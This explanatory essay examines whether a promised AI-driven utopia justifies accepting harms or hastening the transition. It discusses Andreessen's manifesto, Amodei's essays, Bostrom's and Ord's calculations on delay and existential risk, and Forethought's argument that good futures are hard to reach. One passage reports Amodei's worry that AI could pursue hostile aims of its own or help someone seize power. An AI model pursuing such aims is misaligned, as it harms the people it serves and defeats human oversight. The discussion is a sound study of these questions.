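# Whether the promise of a technological utopia justifies accepting harms or hastening the transition

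## The question and the terms it needs

Many people expect a technology to bring human life to a turning point, after which it will be far better. Today the technology they have in mind is usually superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, and their hopes include cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and much longer lives. Some of them argue that because so much good lies beyond the turning point, society should accept harms on the way to it, try to reach it sooner, or both.

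Medicine is the plainest case. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been blocked "a form of murder". The reasoning is that AI would find cures, people die every day without them, and so anyone who slows AI lets some of those people die. The podcast episode *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, from the Center for Humane Technology, presents the same argument in order to dispute it, and mentions that advocates of speed call the people whom faster progress would have saved the "invisible graveyard".

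The cost of delay is the good that people lose, or the deaths that occur, because a transition comes later. *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that bringing the cures forward by a year could save over 60 million lives. About that many people die worldwide each year from all causes, so the figure assumes a technology that stops nearly all deaths as soon as it arrives.

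Even someone who could benefit greatly from a cure may not want it to come as fast as possible. Emma Pierson, an AI professor, carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. She wrote *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* for The Atlantic a few weeks after surgeons removed her ovaries. She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, because the data come from biological experiments and clinical trials that cannot run at the speed of a computer. She would welcome powerful AI if a cure were its only result, but she thinks institutions are unready for everything else it would do. Other patients may well choose differently, but her essay distinguishes the value of a cure from the value of the whole transition that might bring it, a distinction missing from the idea of the "invisible graveyard".

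### Transition narratives and what people conclude from them

A transition narrative is an account in which a flawed present passes through a decisive turning point into a transformed future. Andreessen's manifesto has all three parts: medicine still "in the stone age", a coming "intelligence takeoff", and a "far superior way of living". He also says that he and his allies are "not Utopians" and that change only happens at the margin. But the argument that a promised future justifies accepting harms requires only that the future be good enough to outweigh the harms that precede it, so this disclaimer matters less than it may seem to.

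People conclude from such narratives that they should accept harm or hasten the transition. Accepting harm means causing damage, allowing it or leaving it unrepaired because one thinks the transition requires it. Hastening the transition means acting to make it come sooner than it otherwise would.

Accepting harms and hastening the transition are separate positions, and a person can hold either one alone. Andreessen mostly argues for hastening. He wants people to drive technology forward deliberately, but he denies that it lowers wages or conflicts with the natural environment, so on his account there is little damage to excuse. A government that let automation destroy a trade, left the workers without help and spread the change over thirty years would be accepting harm without hastening anything. Someone can also believe the promise and still want to go slower. Samrat X and Sharma (2026)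 report in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who head rival AI developers, now back calls to slow down. The two journalists suspect that the executives' motives may be self-serving, and a developer can back such a call without slowing down.

### The argument in six premises

The full argument needs six premises.

1. **The promised future would be very good.** This is false if people in that future would lack something that matters more than what they had gained, such as control over their own lives.
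2. **The transition would probably bring that future.** This is false if the technology could not deliver the promised goods, or if it would more probably end in catastrophe.
3. **Bringing it sooner is worth a lot.** This is false if people lose little by waiting, or if waiting improves the odds of a good outcome by enough to repay the loss.
4. **The harms in question are needed.** This is false if society could reach the same future, at about the same time, without them.
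5. **The benefit outweighs the harms.** This is false if an honest count makes the harms larger, or if gains to some people cannot make up for losses to others.
6. **Those who impose the harms are entitled to do so.** This is false if the people who suffer them have a right against such treatment and have not waived it, or if the decision was never the imposers' to make.

The case for hastening the transition needs nothing beyond premise 3 if speed harms nobody. If speed adds harm or risk, the case also needs the other three premises. The case for accepting harm does not need premise 3, because someone may think some harm is unavoidable however slowly the transition comes.

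Critics disagree about which part of the argument fails. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) disputes that the future would be good, arguing that people fear AI will cost them human agency and purpose, and that a cure for cancer would not relieve that fear. This is a claim about what people fear, and they could be wrong about what will happen. If they are right, though, a long list of cures does not establish premise 1.

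Others grant that the future could be wonderful but deny that haste leads there. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* is a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that predicts human extinction from superintelligence. It concedes that people would die because of a delay if the technology were safe, but says that a superintelligence built in a rush would kill those same people. It also rejects the idea that humanity must choose between having the benefits now and never having them.

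That last point is harder than it looks, because the value of speed depends on whether a pause would ever end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong author wolajacy (2026) thinks it might not, because much of the current progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum and might not return after a pause. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this worry baffling. She compares it to a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if the technology is so valuable, people will not forget about it. Her reply deals well with the danger of a permanent stop, but less well with the danger of a very long one, which people who are already seventy might not outlive.

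### Three kinds of harm

"Harm" covers quite different things in these disputes, and an argument that excuses one kind may do nothing for another.

Some harms are certain and fall on identifiable people. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, mentions AI tools that undress people in pictures on Twitter, and asks whether a cure for cancer would make the whole list of present nuisances and injuries worth it. A woman in one of those pictures can reasonably ask whether her humiliation contributed anything to finding a cure. Pointing to the size of the eventual benefit does not answer her question, which is about premise 4.

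A second kind is a risk spread over everyone. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sees a 50% chance of disaster from pressing ahead at full speed. Nobody can identify a victim beforehand, and there may be none, but the risk extends to people who have never used the technology and had no say in it. The 50% is one expert's judgement and no one can measure the true figure, but the structure of the problem would be the same at 5%.

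The third kind is withheld help, where people go without something because money and attention have gone to the transition. In the Center for Humane Technology episode, the physician Emilia Javorsky compares more than $540 billion of spending on superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026 with the US National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget, a ratio of 75 to 1. The comparison shows the difference in scale, but not that any of the larger sum would otherwise have gone to cancer patients. She also says that venture funding for new biotech ideas is at a ten-year low. This is closer to evidence of withheld help, because venture investors do choose between biotech and AI, but it doesn't establish that AI drew the money away.

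Attention is even harder to trace. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that talk of civilisational transformation, whether hopeful or apocalyptic, draws attention away from more immediate problems such as biased algorithms, environmental damage and lost jobs. The paper is a theoretical reading of statements by industry leaders, so it proposes a mechanism but doesn't measure how much attention shifted.

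Both slowing AI and hastening it can mean withholding help. One patient may die because AI came late, and another because a cancer laboratory lost its funding to AI. Other people's choices might have provided the help that each patient lacked, so an advocate of speed who counts the first death has to count the second as well.

### Expected value, consequentialism and side constraints

One can compare options with uncertain results by their expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

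Suppose a disease will kill 1,000 people unless they get a new drug. If doctors give it out now, there is an 80% chance that it saves all 1,000 and a 20% chance that it saves none of them and kills 500 healthy people who took it as a precaution. If each life saved counts as plus one and each life lost to the drug as minus one, the expected value of acting now is 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 500 = 700. A year of testing would cut the chance of failure to 5%, but 100 patients would die in the meantime. The expected value of waiting would be 0.95 × 900 − 0.05 × 500 = 830, so waiting is better. If 300 patients would die during the year, the expected value of waiting falls to 640, and the doctors should start now. The two options have equal expected value at about 237 deaths.

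Much of the debate over the pace of AI has this form. The 20% corresponds to the transition risk, the one-off chance that the transition ends in catastrophe, and the patients who die during testing correspond to the losses from delay. Unlike drug failure rates, which come from trials, estimates of transition risk rest on judgement.

Consequentialism is the family of moral views on which the right act is the one with the best outcome, or the best expected outcome where results are uncertain. Consequentialists can count more than lives when they judge an outcome, such as fairness and trust, but they don't accept moral reasons that are independent of outcomes. For them, premise 6 adds little to the argument, because anyone who has correctly established that the benefit outweighs the harms has also shown that imposing those harms is right.

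Many people think this reasoning leaves something out. Suppose the researchers could finish their testing in a week if they secretly infected ten people. This would save close to 100 patients who would otherwise have died waiting, and at most ten people would die. A side constraint is a moral limit on what one may do to a person, even when breaking it would produce more good. A side constraint against using people in this way rules the plan out. This constraint differs from a heavy penalty in the calculation, because someone bound by it may not infect ten people even to stop a rival laboratory from infecting twenty.

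Constraints apply most clearly to harm that is certain and done to identifiable people. Risk is harder to handle, since every driver imposes a little of it on every pedestrian, and a rule against all risk would forbid ordinary life. Constraints usually don't cover failing to help, so Andreessen's word "murder" matters because it would bring preventable deaths under the constraints. A consequentialist can agree that a preventable death is equally bad whether somebody caused it or allowed it. Most believers in side constraints would say that when a patient dies for lack of a cure, the disease killed the patient, though they might hesitate if a government had forbidden a laboratory to finish a cure that was nearly ready.

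### Whose good counts

The sum also depends on whose good it includes. On the impersonal view, the good of all possible future people counts, whether or not they will exist whatever we choose. On the person-affecting view, only the good of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose counts. Nobody is worse off on this view if a possible person is never born, because that person misses nothing.

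The two views differ most over existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. If everyone died tomorrow, the loss under the person-affecting view would be some eight billion deaths. Under the impersonal view, it would also include everyone who might have lived later. *Why I reject the longtermist argument*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that a future in space could eventually hold far more than 10^23 human lives. *The standard case for delaying AI*, from the same forum, describes how people commonly infer from this that even a slight reduction in the risk is worth more than speed, because extinction would remove nearly all future value, while delay would only postpone the good future a little.

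Delay is far worse if only people alive now count, because many of them will die before a late transition arrives. But whether we count only them or all future people, the case for waiting also depends on how dangerous the transition is and whether waiting makes it safer. Someone who cares only about the living still has reason to wait if the transition is likely to kill them, and counting every future person gives no reason to wait if waiting doesn't reduce the risk.

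The definition of existential risk also covers more than extinction. wolajacy holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. If permanently stopping development would cause a civilisation to lose most of what it could have become, then stopping is itself an existential catastrophe, and advocates of speed and advocates of caution can both claim to be preventing one.

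## What advocates of an AI transition promise and how the promise can be tested

The idea of a technological turning point is older than today's AI companies. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity* that humanity was on the edge of a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth", and that the creation of minds more intelligent than our own would cause it. He called this change the Singularity.

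### The Singularity and the case for speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky was a teenager when he came across the idea in one of Vinge's books. He recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) that he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". When he announced it in *Sites* (1996), he offered readers "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an interim meaning of life.

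That is a clear case of hastening the transition. But according to the same announcement, the essay also explains why it is futile to discuss life after the Singularity, and if nobody can say anything about that life, nobody can say that it will be good. Yudkowsky seems to have relied on intelligence itself as the reason to expect a good outcome. In a passage quoted in Toph's Notes, he argued that problems are hard only relative to a level of intelligence, and that a large enough increase would make all of them "obvious". Even if he was right, a mind that could easily cure cancer might not want to.

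Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, listed the technologies and resources needed to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution to pursue it. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000, but its purpose later changed. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly make themselves smarter. Yudkowsky, who went on to co-write *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still believed in the Singularity but no longer wanted to reach it quickly.

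The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the Singularity to a much larger audience with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He extrapolated from the falling price of computing to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, with far longer lives and a merger of human and machine intelligence. He discussed grave dangers, such as engineered viruses, but argued that giving up whole fields of technology would deprive people of the benefits and would take a totalitarian state to enforce. Kurzweil accepts serious risk for the sake of progress, though he wants defences against it. He doesn't particularly argue for hastening the transition, because he expects the trend to continue anyway.

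Marc Andreessen argues for hastening the transition. He promises progress with no end state. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) quotes his description of technology as "the engine of perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance". He claims that slowing AI is a form of murder because he thinks AI can prevent deaths from causes that range, as TechRadar quotes him, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire". He names no grave risk from AI to weigh against these deaths. His manifesto mentions "existential risk" only as one of the slogans of a "demoralization campaign" against technology.

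Fortune (2023) made two objections to the murder claim: hardly anyone wants to slow AI in medicine, and AI could also end lives. The first is weaker than it looks, because medical researchers also use the general-purpose models that some people want to slow, so a pause could unintentionally delay cures. The second is much stronger, because someone who counts the deaths from delay but not those from haste hasn't compared the two options.

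Kris Yotam's wiki describes Andreessen's manifesto as one for effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technological progress, and AI above all, to go as fast as possible. The movement's 2022 founding statement professed no particular allegiance to biological life. On that view, a future in which machines replaced humanity might count as a success, so hastening the transition could include accepting the end of humanity. Andreessen, by contrast, promises benefits to people, and agreeing with him about car crashes gives a reader no reason to accept the founding statement's position on biological life.

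### What the heads of the laboratories promise

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has both warned about AI and argued for hastening it. He wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* contrasted him with Andreessen as someone who agreed that something should be done about AI. His later essays are more cheerful. In "The Intelligence Age" (2024), he suggested that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away and looked forward to fixing the climate and settling space. He also urged building much more computing infrastructure so that AI would not end up mostly a tool for the rich. In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), he expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would be getting rich so fast that it could consider policies it could never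 afford before. He therefore argues for accepting job losses in the expectation that later wealth will make up for them. He still names the risks, and he wants researchers to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably act as people intend, before superintelligence becomes cheap and widespread.

The most detailed promise comes from Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes the AI model Claude. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He guesses that this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could make biology's major discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would squeeze 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. Among the results he hopes for are:

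- treatment or prevention of nearly all natural infectious disease;
- a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths;
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease;
- a human lifespan of about 150 years.

He says that no rigorous method lies behind the list and that the details will almost certainly prove wrong.

People who cite *Machines of Loving Grace* for its predicted cures tend to leave out that its author, Dario Amodei, is less confident outside medicine. He is hopeful but not confident that AI will bring very fast growth to poor countries, and he sees "no strong reason" to expect it to favour democracy and peace. He also thinks that the present economic system will stop making sense in the long run, and that nobody has yet worked out a good replacement.

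The essay calls for speed only on geopolitical grounds. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to build powerful AI quickly and to deny its rivals the chips they would need, because he fears what an authoritarian state would do if it built it first. He dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he suspects that the pace he describes is already close to the limit of what society can absorb.

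In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei worries that AI could pursue hostile aims of its own, that terrorists could use it for mass destruction, and that a government or company could use it to seize power. He also fears an economic shock and unforeseen side effects of rapid change. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the essay as a "warning to the world", but Amodei calls humanity's odds good and sees a "hugely better world" on the other side of these dangers.

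Amodei argues in the same essay that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable because other companies or authoritarian countries would carry on. He does favour a slight moderation, in which export controls on chips would hold the autocracies back for a few years and the democracies could use part of that lead to build more carefully. This argument for accepting risk hardly depends on utopia. It rests on the claim that nobody can stop, so it would be just as strong if the future he hopes for were only modestly better than the present. That claim could change with politics, and the two journalists in the previous section reported that Amodei himself later backed calls to slow down. He also wants the harms addressed, proposing higher taxes on the winners and expecting companies like his own to look after displaced staff.

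### Whether the promised future would be good

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought in MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), argues that even if all of this works, the future could lose most of the value that was within reach. Its example is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace, do almost anything they like, and have restored the Earth to a natural paradise.

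Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Getting richer has not reliably helped people recognize such wrongs. The last few centuries made people much richer but also brought industrial farming, in which tens of billions of animals a year live in misery. Forethought thinks this suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Even if it cancels less than that, the example suggests that abundance can increase the harm a moral mistake does.

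Digital minds would make new mistakes possible. It could be terrible to build minds that can suffer and treat them as property. But if people give those minds full voting rights, they could soon outnumber human voters and take control, which would be a disaster on any view that gives human values special importance. There may be no option that is safe on every reasonable view.

Forethought offers a simple model of why one flaw could matter so much. Suppose the value of the future depends on five factors, perhaps including happiness, freedom and variety. Give the future a score between 0 and 1 on each, and multiply the scores. A future that scores one half on everything has a value of

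0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03,

or about 3% of the maximum. A future with four perfect scores and one score of 0.1 gets only 0.1, although its average score is 0.82. Even 0.9 on every factor leaves just 59%. If each score is random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely and no factor affecting another, the expected value is again about 3%, and three futures in four fall below roughly 3.4%.

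These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions, which Forethought presents as a toy model. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other things right too. If all five random scores always moved together, the expected value would be one sixth, or about 17%. Multiplying the scores is also a strong assumption. In the essay's example, someone whose life is excellent except for chronic pain may be little better off than average, which shows that one bad factor can spoil others. But multiplying also implies that a zero for health makes a person's friendships worthless, and few people in pain would agree.

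Some critics would object to the whole scale, on which Forethought sets extinction at 0 and the best future that humanity could realistically achieve at 1. A future is worth less than 0.5 if it is worse than a coin toss between the best future and extinction. So if common-sense utopia is worth only 0.03, people living in it should be willing to risk extinction for a small chance of something better. Forethought accepts a version of this conclusion. If its view is right, a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction is better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that would be "truly wonderful".

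Most people would refuse that gamble, and some theories of value support that choice. On an unbounded view, value has no ceiling. In the version Forethought finds most plausible, value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a superb civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the achievable value. On a bounded view, value has a ceiling, and a happy and free civilisation in one solar system might already be close to it. Forethought calls views of this sort "easygoing".

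Forethought replies that most ceilings don't have this effect. If the ceiling applies to the value of the entire universe, humanity's share is so small that value still rises almost in proportion to resources. If good and bad things have separate ceilings, a future can be less than half as good as possible when one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources goes to something bad. An easygoing view has to set a low ceiling on humanity's own contribution and subtract the bad from the good before applying it. Forethought finds this combination implausible. But showing that only a few theories make utopia easy doesn't show that those theories are wrong. Someone who is more confident in the judgement that a common-sense utopia would be wonderful than in any formula for value can reasonably keep the judgement and look for a formula that fits it.

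Premise 1 requires only a very good future, and three per cent of the best achievable future could still be enormously better than the present. A parent whose child has leukaemia can value a cure without considering the other 97%. So the argument doesn't refute the promise of cures, but it does undermine the belief that survival and abundance are enough. It also draws attention to lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to reverse. If one generation hurriedly decides who owns digital minds, or who may claim other solar systems, it could be deciding for everyone who comes after.

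### Whether there is a decisive turning point

Premise 2 is that the transition would probably bring the promised future. It fails if the transition ends in catastrophe, but it can also fail if very capable AI arrives and the world changes only slowly.

In late 2026, believers in a decisive turning point could cite substantial evidence. In May, The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In January,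 Amodei had claimed only that models were "beginning to make progress" on unsolved mathematical problems.

He had also described a feedback loop in which AI writes code that speeds up the building of the next AI, and he thought that the models might build their successors without human help within one or two years. If that happens, capabilities could rise suddenly. Sceptics dispute whether the rest of the world would change as suddenly.

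In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They argue that how fast society changes will depend more on how quickly people and organisations can adapt than on what the models can do. They think many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics overlook this, sharing a belief that superintelligence would remove every obstacle.

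This is a little unfair to Amodei, whose prediction of a compressed century Kapoor and colleagues link to as an example. His essay lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He rejects the idea of a transformation within days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". But he expects AI to find ways around most of these limits within a decade, while Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to remain the bottleneck unless people reform them.

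Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the results. The Riemann proof is consistent with this because Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Programmers can also check much of their work by running the code. But researchers can't check whether a question is worth a year's effort until at least the end of that year.

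Rejected papers are weak evidence about the long run, though, because they measure only what agents could do in 2026. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve, but their argument about institutions would hold even if the next agents wrote excellent papers. Two of them had already made that argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which says that technologies spread through an economy decades after their invention because people have to reorganise their work around them.

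Amodei answers that businesses are taking up AI much faster than any earlier technology, and that where old firms are slow, new ones may replace them. He writes that slow adoption will "merely buy us time". Such replacement is plausible for software companies, where a new firm can start with a few laptops, but much less so for hospitals, courts and power grids.

If the change comes industry by industry, the transition will have no clear "before" and "after". A worker who accepts a loss now for the sake of a transformed future can't be sure when that future has arrived, or whether it has arrived for someone else instead.

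### How fast the cures could come

Amodei is most confident about medicine. He thinks a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that cleverer researchers could have made many of them sooner. Scientists knew of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded where decades of physics modelling had not. Both examples support his claim that more intelligence would speed up discovery, but they come from the early stages of developing a treatment, and patients benefit only at the end.

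Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four in the laboratory and six in trials and approval. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, that work takes 0.4 years and the whole process takes 6.4, so the drug arrives only about 1.6 times as fast. For the total to fall to one year, roughly what Amodei expects, trials and approval would have to shrink from six years to about seven months.

Amodei argues that clinical trials could go faster. He says they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and doctors need a huge study to detect such a small effect and weigh it against the side effects. A drug that clearly cured people would need far fewer patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

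The vaccines are a favourable case, since a trial during a pandemic quickly shows who falls ill. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to continue until people have grown old without the disease, however well the drug works. Amodei recognises that drugs against ageing have the same problem. He hopes for reliable biological markers that would show within months whether a treatment was slowing ageing, and he admits that doctors might double the human lifespan without being able to tell for years. AI might well speed up the search for such markers, but researchers would still have to confirm that a good reading at sixty means a longer life.

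Testing more drugs in parallel helps more. If AI allows ten times as many good drugs to enter trials at once, ten times as many can come out six years later, even though each drug's trials take as long as before. That would transform medicine, but too late for someone with two years to live. It would also require far more trial patients, doctors and clinics, the kind of bottleneck Kapoor and colleagues have in mind.

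After approval, a treatment still has to reach people. Amodei argues that medicine does this well, because doctors and patients generally use drugs that work. The record of medical software is less encouraging. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool from the hospital software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It was far simpler than the models of 2026, so its failure is weak evidence about what they can do, but hospitals will still have to find out whether a new tool works on their own patients.

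Money is the other obstacle. Amodei puts average income per person at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and says it would be a "terrible moral failure" if the benefits stayed in rich countries. A cure that most of the world couldn't afford would fulfil the promise for only some of the people who had lived through the transition.

Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask what stands in the way of testing drugs in computer simulations and how regulators could work differently, rather than give up on AI in medicine because trials are slow. These questions matter to anyone who wants new drugs sooner. Once AI has cut the laboratory work on the ten-year drug to 0.4 years, doubling the speed of that work again saves about ten weeks, while halving the time for trials and approval saves three years.

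## The cost of delay when future generations count

On the impersonal view, the harm of a late transition goes beyond the deaths of people who miss a cure. If humanity could one day settle other stars, each year of delay also means a year without the people who could have lived there. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives this amounts to. He concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though the number is enormous and seems to make an overwhelming case for hastening technology.

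### Bostrom's estimate and why it favours safety

Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. He conservatively supposes that ten billion people could live around each star, which makes 10<sup>23</sup> people at any one time. If a life lasts about a century, a century of delay loses 10<sup>23</sup> lives. A century has roughly three billion seconds, so each second of delay loses more than ten trillion (10<sup>13</sup>) lives.

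His larger count includes people who exist as computer simulations. He assumes that an advanced civilisation could use one star to power 10<sup>42</sup> computing operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Each star could then support 10<sup>25</sup> minds and the supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>, so each second of delay loses about 10<sup>29</sup> lives.

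On either count, bringing space settlement forward by one second would apparently do more good than any charity ever has, so someone who wants there to be as many good lives as possible seems to have a reason to work only on speeding up technology.

But extinction would lose far more than delay. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years and that every year of it would be equally good. A year's delay loses one billionth of its value. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains 1% of its value in expectation, which is as much as this many years of delay would lose:

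0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000

Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom estimates that for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. This estimate doesn't depend on how many lives are lost per second of delay, because a more populous future increases the loss from delay and the loss from extinction in the same proportion.

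Delay also causes a loss that Bostrom's calculation leaves out, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) estimates this loss at about one part in five billion of humanity's potential each year. At that rate, a delay of 50 million years would lose as much potential as a one-percentage-point increase in existential risk.

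By Bostrom's calculation, a century's delay would be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by as little as one part in ten million, but someone still has to show that it would. The same arithmetic lets a tiny change in risk outweigh almost any present harm, which is why some critics charge that such calculations could justify atrocities.

### What the calculation assumes

Bostrom assumes aggregation, meaning that he adds up benefits and harms to different people into one total, in which the ten-trillionth happy life counts for as much as the first. He allows some departure from this, for instance if a civilisation's variety is part of what makes it good. Giving up strict aggregation weakens the case for speed more than the case for safety. If value has an upper limit, there may be little hurry to reach other stars, but extinction would still prevent every later century of happiness.

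Bostrom also assumes that a benefit matters equally whenever it comes. Economists often discount future wellbeing, counting it for a little less each year. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a one-year delay reduces the future's value by about 1%, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year rather than ten million. Bostrom says his conclusion can hold with some discounting, but the rate has to be very low. For a percentage point to justify even a thousand years of delay, the rate would have to be about 0.001% a year.

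In a book chapter, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord argues against discounting wellbeing at all. Discounting money makes sense because later generations will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. But a year of pain in 2150 is just as bad as a year of pain now. He also cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when a benefit arrives if it goes to somebody else.

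Even without discounting, a continuing risk of extinction has much the same effect. If humanity faced a 0.1% risk of extinction every year forever, it could expect to last about another thousand years, and removing one percentage point of risk today would add only about ten years. The philosopher David Thorstad has pressed this objection. According to a *Summary* of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum, reducing risk becomes overwhelmingly valuable only if humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will pass. Many transition narratives assume this, since they expect superintelligence to protect humanity from all other dangers. If that protection is doubtful, so is the figure of ten million years.

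### What happens if all progress comes a year sooner

Bostrom finds speed much less important than safety. Ord asks whether speed is good at all. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he imagines every kind of progress happening a year earlier, including progress in science, the economy, institutions and morals.

If quality of life improves over time, its graph is a curve that rises from left to right. Bringing progress forward by a year shifts the whole curve one year to the left, so life is better at every date than it would have been. This is the usual case for progress. But humanity will not last forever, so the curve must end somewhere.

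If something outside human control fixes the end date, such as an asteroid or the death of the sun, the new curve keeps rising for one more year. Humanity skips a year at today's quality of life and gains one at the final, higher quality. If progress itself causes the end, for instance because someone eventually invents a weapon that kills everyone, then the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity skips a year at today's quality without gaining one later.

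A future of five periods, with quality rising from 1 to 5, shows the difference:

- **No change:** 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15
- **One period sooner, end date fixed:** 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20
- **One period sooner, end comes sooner too:** 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14

If the end date is fixed, humanity gains the final period, worth 6, and loses the present one, worth 1, for a net gain of 5. If the end date moves forward too, humanity only loses the present period. If *p* is the probability that the end date is fixed, the expected gain is 6*p* − 1, so moving progress forward is worthwhile if *p* is above about 17%. In Ord's own example, the final years are ten times as good as the present, so a 10% chance of a fixed end is enough. He considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

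Moving progress forward by a year changes the total value of the future by about one year's worth, whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion. Cutting existential risk saves a share of the entire future, so it becomes more valuable the longer that future is. This supports Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed for another reason.

As Ord notes in the chapter, the result reverses if the present is worse than nothing, because skipping a year of it is then a gain. Forethought comes close to this view of the present when it suggests that the suffering of farmed animals may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Someone who thought this suffering outweighed all the good in the present, and that progress would end it, could favor faster progress even if it also brought humanity's end forward.

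### Replies in defence of progress

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a Substack essay, accepts Ord's framework but argues that people should act as if something external will end humanity at a fixed time. A civilisation that destroys itself was probably short-lived and badly governed, and probably never spread far into space. The most valuable futures are therefore mostly ones in which humanity lasts until something external stops it, and faster progress helps in those futures.

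This reply is partly right, because a civilisation spread across many stars may have a far better final year than one confined to Earth, and the quality of the final year matters in Ord's sum. The point about dying young doesn't help, though, because a longer future adds nothing to the value of moving progress forward. The essay also concedes that self-inflicted endings may be much more likely than external ones. If they are 15 times as likely, the chance of a fixed end is one in 16, or about 6%, and the final year would have to be more than 16 times as good as the present, rather than ten times.

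Another defence is to discount future benefits, which Ord refuses to do. A commenter on the Progress Forum thread *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* raised this as a first reaction. Discounting can make faster progress look good because it gives little weight to the year lost at the end. Ord replies that progress would then be good only because society neglects the people who lose that year, and few advocates of progress would want to defend it on those terms.

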